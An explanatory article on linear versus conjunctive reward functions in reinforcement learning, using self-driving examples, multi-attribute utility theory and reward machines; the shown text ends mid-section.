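# Linear and conjunctive reward functions, and why reward weights are tuned by trial and error

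## Rewards, attributes and weights

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, through practice. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Someone has to write the reward function, which is the rule that produces the reward. This is easy for chess, where the rule can give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. In most physical tasks several things matter at once, and designers usually measure each of them, multiply each measurement by a weight, and add up the results. This kind of reward function is linear. A conjunctive reward function is high only when the behaviour meets every requirement, such as both reaching the destination and hitting nothing on the way.

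Much of the discussion of this choice concerns self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the problem in a short passage. The paper reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines the reward functions of ten in detail.

### From a policy to an expected return

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. For a car, the state might include its position, its speed and the vehicles around it, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. In driving simulators, the agent typically chooses a new action every tenth of a second. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, such as one car trip.

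The reward function R takes a state, the action, and the state that follows, and gives a number. Adding these numbers over the whole trajectory gives the return:

G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where t counts the steps of the trip. Economists and decision theorists would call G a utility function, meaning a function that scores a whole outcome so that the better policy is the one with the higher average score.

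One policy produces many different trips because traffic varies, other drivers make mistakes, and the policy itself may involve chance. A reinforcement-learning agent therefore aims for the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy. Running the policy many times and averaging the returns gives an estimate of J(π). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes maximizing expected return as an instance of the older principle of maximum expected utility.

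The running example, from Knox and colleagues, compares three outcomes of a car trip: the car arrives safely, it drives well until it crashes halfway, or it never leaves its parking place. Nearly everyone would rank arriving safely first, staying parked second and crashing last.

A reward function can get that order right and still lead the agent to take too much risk, because the risk it accepts also depends on the sizes of the returns. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give arriving a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that arrives on nine trips out of ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is more than the 0 for staying parked. An agent trained on these numbers would therefore learn to accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash rather than stay parked.

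Many set-ups also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, so later rewards count for less. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a smaller γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces γ to keep the return meaningful when a robot runs for ever, because the sum of its rewards can otherwise be infinite.

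Discounting can change which policy is best. In an example from Knox, an agent repeats one of two loops forever. One loop gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 2 a step later, so the better choice switches from the first loop to the second as γ rises above 0.5. In driving, even a γ close to 1 greatly reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward 22.9 seconds away counts for a tenth of its undiscounted value. A one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h takes a minute, or 600 steps, so at the start of the trip a reward for arriving counts for about 0.25% of its undiscounted value.

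A car trip ends, so its return is finite without discounting. Knox and colleagues therefore judge reward functions by undiscounted returns, although nearly all the papers they reviewed discount during training to help the algorithm learn. The returns below are also undiscounted.

### Attributes, weights and two different sums

An attribute is a measured aspect of an outcome that affects the outcome's value. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. Published rewards cover a narrower range. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA. The most common reward terms in these papers concern collisions, speed,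 and distance from the centre of the lane.

A weight is the number by which the designer multiplies an attribute before adding. With attributes x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the linear reward is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A weight's sign shows whether more of the attribute is good or bad, and its size sets how much each unit counts. Because the weighted attributes are added together, a good score on one can compensate for a bad score on another, at a rate set by the weights.

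Some papers present their reward as a plain sum without weights, but the terms usually already include them. For example, Knox and colleagues list a reward for crossing intersections that Isele and colleagues published in 2018. It gives −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The attributes are the number of steps, collision (yes or no) and arrival (yes or no), and their weights are −0.01, −10 and 1.

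This formula adds different attributes within a single step, while the return adds the rewards of successive steps. A toy trip from Knox's slides, split here into its two attributes, involves both sums. The car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 when it crashes at the fifth step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (weight 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
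| Collision (weight −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Weighting and adding down a column gives the reward for one step, and adding along the bottom row gives the return. The order makes no difference. Whoever first totals each attribute over the trip and then applies the weights gets 1 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 3 again. In symbols,

G(τ) = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(t) = Σᵢ wᵢXᵢ

where Xᵢ is the total of attribute i over the trip. So a linear reward function gives a linear utility function, provided that the weights stay the same from step to step and there is no discounting.

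The totals Xᵢ have to be quantities that somebody cares about, which a designer can overlook when choosing per-step rewards. Jaritz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a car-racing game, and one of the rewards they tried was the car's speed along the track at each step. Speed added up over time is distance, so a successful drive on the 9.87 km track earns the same return whatever the car's speed. Knox and colleagues calculate that return as 1,065,960. A faster car collects larger rewards but over fewer steps. If one lap is the whole task, only something outside the sum, such as discounting, favours the faster car. Knox advises designers to look for a per-step measure of each attribute that adds up to its value for the whole trajectory. Elapsed time is one such measure, since the tenths of a second add up to the length of the trip.

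Return is by definition a sum of rewards over time, but designers choose whether to add attributes within a step. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), for example, multiplies progress by penalty factors at each step and still adds the results over time.

### A real linear reward

When Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced the simulator of that name, they also trained a reinforcement-learning agent to drive in it. As Knox and colleagues list it, with distance in metres, the reward at each step was

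r = 1·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

The symbol Δ means "change since the previous step".

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Δd | Progress along the shortest route to the goal, in metres | 1 |
| Δv | Change in speed, in km/h | 0.05 |
| Δc | New collision damage | −0.00002 |
| Δs | Change in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk | −2 |
| Δo | Change in the share of the car that overlaps the opposite lane | −2 |

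The original paper gives distance in kilometres with a weight of 1,000, which comes to the same thing.

Because every term is a change, its sum over a trip depends only on the difference between the end and the start. A car that speeds up to 60 km/h and later stops gains nothing overall from the speed term. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves, so without discounting the total is the same whether it stays there for a second or a minute. Collision damage, however, accumulates, and the car never earns back the points it loses.

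Knox and colleagues calculated the return for each of the three trips. They assumed a one-kilometre route, a final speed of 60 km/h on the two trips where the car moves, and a crash that leaves the car entirely outside its lane with total damage, counted as 1.

| Trip | Distance | Speed | Damage | Out of lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
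| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crash scores about 501 points more than staying parked. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published rewards, and the crash scores higher under seven of them.

The damage figure is somewhat uncertain because Dosovitskiy and colleagues state no range for it. A later version of the simulator's documentation, CARLA's *Measurements*, gives collision intensity in kilogram-metres per second. On that scale, a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops dead would register about 25,000, which would subtract half a point from the reward. Versions before 0.8.0 did not use these units. If they used centimetres instead of metres, the penalty would be 50 points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write of a "large negative reward" for hitting a pedestrian, which fits the larger scale better than a range from 0 to 1. On any of these scales,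 the car that crashes still scores far higher than the parked car, because half a kilometre of progress is worth 500 points.

The five terms also differ in kind. A passenger cares about progress and damage for their own sake. Knox and colleagues class the penalty for overlapping the opposite lane as reward shaping, extra reward that guides learning but is not part of what the designer values. Crossing into the other lane is usually a bad idea, but it may be the right way to avoid hitting a child in the road.

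### Four claims about linear rewards

In section 5.2 of their paper, Knox and colleagues try to write down three attributes of a driving reward: progress, obeying the law, and passenger experience. They have difficulty with each attribute, and then with combining them.

1. **Designers commonly assume that the reward is linear.** Reviews of driving research bear this out. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, report that researchers commonly use a linear combination of factors. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the publications they reviewed add their terms up. They cite thirteen that use a plain sum and nine with hand-tuned weights. In 2025 Jaeger and colleagues still described recent designs as additive, with trade-offs that need careful tuning.

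2. **Linearity can be the wrong assumption, for example if success is a conjunction.** Their example is a utility function with only two values, where success means reaching the destination without a collision. The claim is conditional. It applies to a designer who really does value trips in this all-or-nothing way, and whether anyone should is a separate matter.

3. **Attributes come in units that may not convert into one another.** Breaking a traffic law can cost a driver a fine, hours spent with police and courts, or time in jail. Knox and colleagues see no obvious rate of exchange between these, and they are all part of a single attribute. Adding metres of progress and the passengers' comfort to the same sum raises the problem again.

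4. **Designers often set the weights by trial and error, possibly in part because they lack a principled way to weigh attributes in different units.** The practice itself is well attested: all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The explanation is a conjecture, and the words "possibly in part" mark it as one. Abouelazm and colleagues lend it some support when they observe that designers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives of driving. But a designer might also adjust weights for a reason that has nothing to do with units, such as getting a particular algorithm to learn at all.

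## When a weighted sum is the right form

A weighted sum fits some preferences exactly and others badly. Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with outcomes measured in several ways at once, gives a precise condition for adding up attributes when choosing between gambles. A policy is a gamble because it leads to different trips with different probabilities. Its attributes can be added up if the designer cares only about how likely each value of each attribute is, not about which values occur together on the same trip.

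### Additive independence

This condition is usually called additive independence. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined it through pairs of gambles that the designer must find equally good. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) treats it as part of a general method for weighing conflicting aims. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, state it for two attributes using only a fair coin. For any two levels of each attribute, x₁ and y₁ for the first and x₂ and y₂ for the second, the designer compares two gambles.

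| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | (x₁, x₂) | (y₁, y₂) |
| Gamble B | (x₁, y₂) | (y₁, x₂) |

Both gambles give each of the four levels half the time and differ only in which levels occur together. The two attributes are additively independent if the designer finds gambles A and B equally good whatever levels go into the table.

One half of the proof is short. Suppose the utility function is additive, so that U(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). Then both gambles have the expected utility

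½[f₁(x₁) + f₁(y₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₂(y₂)]

and the designer has to be indifferent between them.

For the other half, suppose the designer is always indifferent. Let y₁ and y₂ be the worst levels, and set U(y₁, y₂) = 0, which is harmless because adding a constant to a utility function changes no ranking. Indifference between A and B then means

½U(x₁, x₂) + ½·0 = ½U(x₁, y₂) + ½U(y₁, x₂)

and doubling both sides gives

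U(x₁, x₂) = U(x₁, y₂) + U(y₁, x₂).

Since y₁ and y₂ are fixed, the first term on the right depends only on the first attribute and the second term only on the second. So the utility function is additive.

If there are two attributes and each has only two levels, best and worst, utility is additive if and only if a coin flip between both at their best and both at their worst is as good as a coin flip between only the first at its best and only the second at its best. Fishburn's result covers any number of attributes of any kind, including yes-or-no attributes such as a collision.

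An additive function is still more general than a linear reward, because f₁ and f₂ can be curves. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one ride service always drops its passengers halfway, while another takes them the whole way on half of its trips and cancels the rest. Average progress is 50% for both, so a reward proportional to progress scores them equally, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. A curved f₁ that gives little credit for half the distance would fix this, and progress could still be added to the other attributes. The designer could also give this reward step by step, as the change in f₁ since the previous step.

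### Two policies that every weighted sum scores equally

The coin-flip test applies to a car trip with two attributes, arriving and avoiding a collision. Policy 1 arrives safely half the time and otherwise crashes before arriving. Policy 2 arrives after a collision half the time and otherwise stays parked.

| | Half the trips | Other half | Chance of arriving | Chance of no collision | Chance of both |
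|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | Arrives safely | Crashes short of the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy 2 | Arrives after a collision | Stays parked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With weight w₁ on arriving and w₂ on avoiding a collision, both policies have an expected return of 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂, so they score the same whatever the weights. The reward that Isele and colleagues used for road intersections, with 1 for arriving and −10 for a collision, gives each policy −4.5, ignoring the small time penalty. A reward of 1 for arriving without a collision and 0 otherwise gives Policy 1 an expected return of 0.5 and Policy 2 an expected return of 0.

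A weighted sum is exactly right only for a designer who is indifferent between the two policies, and many people would not be. Someone who runs a delivery service and counts only clean deliveries would want Policy 1, since Policy 2 never makes one. Someone else might prefer Policy 2 because its worst trip is less bad. A passenger who is both hurt and stranded on the road may be much worse off than one who is only hurt or only stranded.

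### Adding a product term

Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, derived a more general form that allows for both of these preferences. It relies on a weaker assumption, mutual utility independence, which means that how the designer ranks gambles on one attribute does not depend on where the other attribute is fixed. For example, a passenger's choice between a sure 30-minute trip and a gamble on 20 or 45 minutes would be the same in a smooth car and a jerky one.

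The derivation uses the fact that two utility functions for the same preferences between gambles can differ only in their scale and their zero point. Fix the second attribute at x₂. As a function of the first attribute, utility must then be a rescaled and shifted copy of what it is when the second attribute is at its worst level y₂:

U(x₁, x₂) = α(x₂)·U(x₁, y₂) + β(x₂), with α(x₂) > 0.

Keep U(y₁, y₂) = 0. Putting x₁ = y₁ shows that β(x₂) = U(y₁, x₂). The same argument with the attributes swapped gives

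U(x₁, x₂) = γ(x₁)·U(y₁, x₂) + U(x₁, y₂).

Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging leads to

[α(x₂) − 1] / U(y₁, x₂) = [γ(x₁) − 1] / U(x₁, y₂).

The left side depends only on x₂ and the right side only on x₁, so both must equal a constant, k. Substituting α(x₂) = 1 + k·U(y₁, x₂) back into the first expression gives

U(x₁, x₂) = U(x₁, y₂) + U(y₁, x₂) + k·U(x₁, y₂)·U(y₁, x₂).

The result is easier to read on a scale from 0 to 1. Let u₁ and u₂ score each attribute from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, and let U run from 0 for worst-worst to 1 for best-best. Write a for the utility of having only the first attribute at its best, and b for having only the second. Then

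U = a·u₁ + b·u₂ + (1 − a − b)·u₁·u₂.

The last coefficient has to be 1 − a − b so that best-best comes to 1.

The sign of the product term's coefficient shows which of the two policies the designer prefers. Policy 1 yields a utility of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected utility is ½. Policy 2 yields a or b with equal probability, so its expected utility is (a + b)/2. The difference is (1 − a − b)/2, which is half the coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, the designer prefers Policy 1 and the attributes are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. If it is negative, the designer prefers Policy 2 and the attributes are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less important. If it is zero, a weighted sum is correct. Abdellaoui and Gonzales credit this interpretation of the sign to Keeney and Raiffa.

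The returns in Knox's slides, 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, show what a weighted sum commits a designer to. Adding 50 and dividing by 60 turns them into 1, 0.83 and 0, so b is 0.83. The slides give no number for arriving after a collision, but a weighted sum leaves no freedom: a must be 0.17, a return of −40. A designer might disagree and hold that arriving is worth nothing once there has been a serious crash. That makes a zero, and the utility function becomes

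U = 0.83·u₂ + 0.17·u₁·u₂.

Under this function avoiding a collision counts on every trip, and arriving counts only on trips without a collision.

Pure conjunction is the case a = b = 0, which leaves U = u₁·u₂. (For yes-or-no attributes, taking the minimum of the two scores gives the same numbers.) It is a boundary case of Keeney's family, because the derivation needs a and b to be above zero. A designer with a = 0 cares about arriving only when there is no collision, so preferences about arriving depend on whether there is a collision. Setting b to zero as well is awkward for driving, because it gives a parked car the same utility as a crashed one.

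The approach extends to more attributes. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives conditions under which a utility function must be either additive or multiplicative. Let kᵢ be the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best and every other attribute at its worst. If the kᵢ add up to 1, the function is additive; otherwise, it is multiplicative. Allowing for products in this way requires no extra information from the designer.

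More flexible forms do take more work to fit. Keeney's survey describes a study by Yntema and Klem of how safe it is to land an aircraft with a given cloud ceiling, visibility and amount of remaining fuel. These attributes might interact, since low fuel matters more when bad visibility may force a second approach. Yntema and Klem fitted a function with eight constants, one for each combination of attributes, to each of twenty US Air Force pilots. They then compared each function's predictions with the pilot's own choices on forty pairs of situations and judged the results satisfactory.

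### The weaker condition for certain outcomes

Before Fishburn's additive theory, economists had one for choices in which every option has a known result. Debreu's version dates from 1960. The theory mainly requires preferential independence, which means that if two outcomes share the same level of some attribute, that level doesn't affect which outcome is better. With three or more attributes, preferential independence and some technical conditions are enough to ensure that some additive function ranks the outcomes correctly. Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain that with two attributes, the theory needs a further assumption about how indifferences fit together.

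Such a function only has to rank outcomes correctly, and many functions give the same ranking. For positive numbers, the product x·y and the sum log x + log y rank every pair of outcomes identically. But their averages can rank gambles differently, and a reinforcement-learning agent maximises an average.

A weighted sum can reproduce a designer's ranking of the four trips even when the designer's utility function is not additive. Suppose the designer ranks arriving safely first, staying parked second, arriving after a collision third and crashing short of the goal last. Giving 1 point for arriving and 2 for avoiding a collision reproduces this order, with totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0. But the designer's utilities, which also reflect attitudes to risk, might be 1, 0.83, 0.05 and 0. Policy 1 then has an expected utility of 0.5 and Policy 2 has 0.44, although both average 1.5 points.

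Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, has an example with money. Someone values x dollars this year and y dollars next year at x + βy, where β is a discount factor. If that person is also risk-averse about the total, with an exponential utility function, the utility is

−e^(−γ(x + βy)) = −e^(−γx)·e^(−γβy)

where γ here measures risk aversion. A plain sum has become a product, purely because of the attitude to risk.

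A linear function can also fail when no risk is involved, because it fixes the rate at which one attribute makes up for another, whatever the amounts. Abbas gives the example of wealth and the air we breathe, where the money needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left.

Conjunction fails even the weaker condition. Arriving determines the score when there is no collision but has no effect on it after one. A weighted sum can't match this, because its weight on arriving would have to be zero after a collision and positive otherwise.

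### Making the conjunction an attribute

Any reward function can be written as a weighted sum if we are free to define new attributes, because the function itself can serve as an attribute. For example, a reward for arriving without a collision is linear if "arrived without a collision" is a single attribute with a weight of 1. Keeney's form is also a weighted sum of three attributes if u₁·u₂ counts as one of them.

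The reply is correct, and useful in practice, because methods that learn weights from data can learn the weight on a product like any other. But if the attributes can be chosen freely, any reward function can be called linear. The designer also still has to notice which combinations matter, and there are many. Eight yes-or-no attributes, as many as Knox and colleagues list for driving, have 255 possible products, counting each attribute on its own. The state must also record earlier collisions, so that the new attribute equals 1 on arrival only if there were none.

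Sometimes the rules of the task already enforce the conjunction. In a reward function by Wang and colleagues that Knox lists, the trip ends with a reward of +100 at the goal or −50 at a collision. If every collision ends the trip, any car that arrives has done so without a collision. The only possible outcomes are then arriving, crashing and staying parked, and a weighted sum can give them any utilities the designer likes. The weights on arriving and crashing are the utilities of those outcomes minus the utility of staying parked. A weight of 1 on arriving and 0 on crashing reproduces the conjunction.

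This does not contradict Fishburn. The "whole product sets" of his title are sets of outcomes that contain every combination of levels, and ending the trip removes one combination. If a designer is content to treat every collision as the end of the task, this may be the best argument for a linear reward. But real cars do scrape a bumper and drive on, and an agent trained under such a rule gets no practice at what to do after a collision.

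*Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) gives a more theoretical argument. Among the three forms it derives, a utility function with no upper or lower limit must be additive unless the designer's preferences over some attribute reverse. Keeney's form with a non-zero product term shows why. Rescaling turns it into a product of two factors, one for each attribute. If neither factor changed sign, the product wouldn't either, and utility would have a limit on one side. So one factor must turn negative somewhere, and from there on an improvement in the other attribute makes the total worse. This is a good reason to add up quantities that could grow without limit, such as profits and losses, but it doesn't apply to arriving and colliding, which are yes-or-no attributes with a best and a worst combination.

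### How well crude linear models predict

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is the classic defence of simple sums. A proper linear model has weights chosen to predict some result as well as possible, while an improper one has weights chosen in another way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. Dawes collected evidence that improper models predict surprisingly well.

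In one case, Dawes used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college to predict how University of Oregon faculty would rate their psychology graduate students. An equally weighted sum of the three correlated 0.48 with the later ratings, while weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half gave a correlation of 0.38. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19, although only 23 of the 111 students could be used for that comparison.

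A study by Yntema and Torgerson bears more directly on conjunctions. They showed people ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness, and gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its scores on the three attributes. Every term in this formula is a product, yet a sum of the scores with equal weights correlated 0.97 with the true values, as high as the best possible linear model. The people's own estimates had an average correlation of 0.84. Dawes attributes the sum's success to the fact that increasing an attribute always moved the value in the same direction, whatever the other attributes were. In that situation a sum puts most cases in roughly the right order.

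A weighted sum correlates fairly well even with an all-or-nothing conjunction. If arriving and avoiding a collision were independent coin flips, their sum would correlate 0.82 with "both". But the sum would still score Policies 1 and 2 equally, which points to a problem with applying Dawes's result to reward design. A correlation measures how well a model ranks a given set of cases on average, but a learning agent searches for the policy with the highest score, so the score needs to be right for the highest-scoring policies.

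Dawes also notes that the result seems to hold generally only if the attributes are not negatively correlated with one another. When X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so the choice between these weights matters little. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero. A designer should expect negative correlation among good policies because, as Keeney observes, once the options that are worse on every objective have been removed, doing better on one objective can mean doing worse on another. For example, if one car is faster than another and no more dangerous, the slower car can be ruled out, and among the cars that remain, the faster ones are more dangerous.

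The paper's most practical example has a similar limit. In the 1970s the Denver police and their critics disagreed about which bullet officers should use. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, and weighted the three ratings equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one then in use and was less likely to injure, and all sides accepted it. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were not beaten by another bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight. An agent that can continuously vary its speed, following distance and route has far more ways to exploit a slightly wrong weight.

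### When one policy meets every requirement

If a policy always arrives and never collides, it has the highest possible score on both attributes, so it is optimal under both the conjunction and a weighted sum with any positive weights. A designer who is sure that such a policy exists and that the agent will find it doesn't need to choose between the two forms.

Near-perfect policies come close to this. If a policy fails to arrive on 1% of trips and has a collision on 1%, it meets both requirements on 98% to 99% of trips, depending on how often the two failures coincide. That overlap was the only difference between Policies 1 and 2, but here it can change the result by at most one percentage point.

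Weights matter again when no policy is perfect. Suppose one policy arrives safely on 98% of trips and stays parked on the other 2%, while a second always arrives but has a collision on 1.5% of trips. The second policy scores higher under the conjunction, by 98.5% to 98%. Under a weighted sum with 1 for arriving and a penalty for collisions, the first scores higher whenever the penalty is above 1.33. Many people would prefer the weighted sum here because, unlike the conjunction, it can treat a collision as worse than a cancelled trip. The argument also assumes that the sum contains only these two terms. If the reward includes travel time, a large enough weight on time can make a faster policy with some collisions beat a slow one that never has any.

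Knox himself advises designers to choose a linear form and "stubbornly try to make it work", though he offers this in a sketch of possible good practice and says in the same slides that there are no best practices yet. The designer starts with the fewest outcome variables that separate success from failure, then adjusts the weights until the reward function ranks probability distributions over outcomes as the designer does. This is reasonable advice, partly because a simple sum is easy to check.

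Comparing distributions can also show the designer when to give up on the linear form, but only if the comparison includes a trip that arrives after a collision. Comparing only arriving safely, staying parked and crashing short of the goal, or gambles among them, will never expose a problem, because whatever utilities those three outcomes have, some pair of weights fits them. If Policy 1 seems better or worse than Policy 2, adjusting the two weights won't help.

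## Success as a conjunction of requirements

Section 2 compared two policies, each with two equally likely outcomes. Policy 1 either arrives safely or crashes short of the goal, while Policy 2 either arrives after a collision or stays parked. A pure conjunction counts a trip only if it meets every requirement, so it is the extreme case of preferring Policy 1. Everyday goals often have this form. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of running the Boston marathon without getting injured. A runner with this goal still goes on practice runs, but lengthens them gradually.

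### Five ways to score a conjunction

Suppose a taxi company scores each trip from 0 to 1 for punctuality and again for comfort. It could combine the two scores in at least five ways:

- All-or-nothing: 1 if both scores reach a threshold, here 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- Minimum: the lower of the two scores.
- Product: one score times the other.
- Geometric mean: the square root of the product (with n scores, the nth root).
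- Sum of logarithms: ln u₁ + ln u₂, which equals the logarithm of the product.

The table adds the ordinary average for comparison.

| Punctuality, comfort | Average | All-or-nothing | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −1.02 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −1.02 |
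| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −1.83 |
| 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

Under the all-or-nothing score, doing well on one requirement can't make up for failing another. A trip with a comfort score of 0.4 fails however punctual it was, and it gets the same overall score as a trip with a comfort score of 0. Improvements above the thresholds don't raise the overall score.

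The minimum allows no compensation either, but it responds to improvements in the worst score. If punctuality and comfort are both 0.4, raising punctuality to 0.9 changes nothing, and a zero on either score makes the result zero. In *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues use the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". Each requirement can be a raw score or a threshold. A cleaning robot told to dust at least half the house and sweep as much as possible scores zero until it has dusted half, then scores the share it has swept.

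With the product, a gain in one score can make up for a proportional loss in the other. Going from scores of 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4 multiplies one by 1.5 and divides the other by 1.5, so the product stays the same. However, no punctuality score can make up for a comfort score of zero.

The geometric mean ranks single trips exactly as the product does, but it can rank gambles differently. A coin flip between a perfect trip and one that scores 0 on both requirements averages 0.5 under either measure. A certain trip that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36 under the product and 0.6 under the geometric mean, so the gamble ranks higher than the certain trip only under the product. The geometric mean also doesn't shrink as the list of requirements grows. Ten scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.35 and a geometric mean of 0.9.

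The sum of logarithms also ranks single trips in the same way, except that a zero gives minus infinity. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of a zero therefore has the same expected score as a policy that gets a zero every time. A designer can prevent this by raising every zero to a small floor such as 0.001, whose logarithm is −6.9. But for yes-or-no requirements, the floor makes the score a weighted sum again. The score is −6.9 times the number of requirements the trip fails, so Policies 1 and 2 score the same. The other four forms all give 1 if the trip meets every yes-or-no requirement and 0 otherwise.

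The score also depends on whether the designer combines the requirements before or after averaging over trips. Policies 1 and 2 both average 0.5 on each requirement, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5 for both. Taking the minimum on each trip and then averaging gives Policy 1 a score of 0.5 and Policy 2 a score of 0. Only the second method measures whether the same trip meets both requirements.

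A Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, also can't express the minimum of the averages. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several expected returns only if a weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. No weighted sum gives the same ranking as the minimum, unless the same return is the lowest under every policy. This result doesn't rule out rewarding success on each trip.

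### Paying the reward step by step

The simplest way to do so is to end the trip at the first collision. The reward is 1 at the step when the car arrives and 0 at every other step, including the collision. Under this rule a car that arrives cannot have collided, so without discounting

G(τ) = 1 if the car arrives without a collision, and 0 otherwise

J(π) = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success).

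The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the one most likely to succeed. A time limit adds a requirement. If the trip ends with a reward of 0 after an hour, success means arriving within the hour without a collision, and the state has to include the time left.

For graded scores, the designer can give the minimum or the product for the whole trip as a reward at its last step, provided that the state keeps track of the scores so far. Applying the formula at every step and adding up the results gives a different reward. Nottingham and colleagues apply theirs at every step, which suits their test task, where an agent on a grid should always stay on the road, avoid hazards and move to the right. It doesn't suit a car trip that can continue after a collision. A car that hit something a minute ago and is now arriving satisfies both "at the destination" and "not colliding" at this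 step, so the minimum would give it the full reward of 1.

### Remembering a collision

If the trip continues after a collision and nothing in the state shows that one has happened, the reward function needs a memory flag, an extra variable "has collided" that starts at 0, changes to 1 at the first collision and stays there. The agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving only if the flag is still 0. The agent must also see the flag, so the flag becomes part of the state and doubles the number of states.

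A penalty for each moment of collision can't always replace the requirement to avoid collisions. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two routes to a goal and should maximise its chance of getting there without entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. Route A goes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal, so it never succeeds. Route B reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters a bad state and stays there for ever. Route B is the right choice for any p below 1.

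Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and −r for every step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The goal is two steps away, so it is worth 0.8² = 0.64 at the start. One step in the bad state costs 0.8r, and being stuck there costs 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 4r. The expected returns are

Route A: 0.64 − 0.8r

Route B: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr.

If p is 0.1, Route B has the higher return whenever r is above 0.16. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.2r on Route B and 0.8r on Route A, so a larger penalty increases the advantage of Route A, the wrong route. Once p reaches 0.2, no penalty can give Route B the higher return. With a flag and no penalty, Route A returns 0 and Route B returns 0.64(1 − p), so Route B ranks higher for every p below 1, and the designer doesn't need to know how slippery the route is.

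### Reward machines and temporal logic

Some requirements need more memory than one flag. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, mention a robot that should earn its reward only after it has opened a freezer, taken something out and closed the freezer again. They write such rewards as reward machines. A reward machine has a limited number of memory states, a rule for moving between them, and a reward function for each move. The collision flag is a small example:

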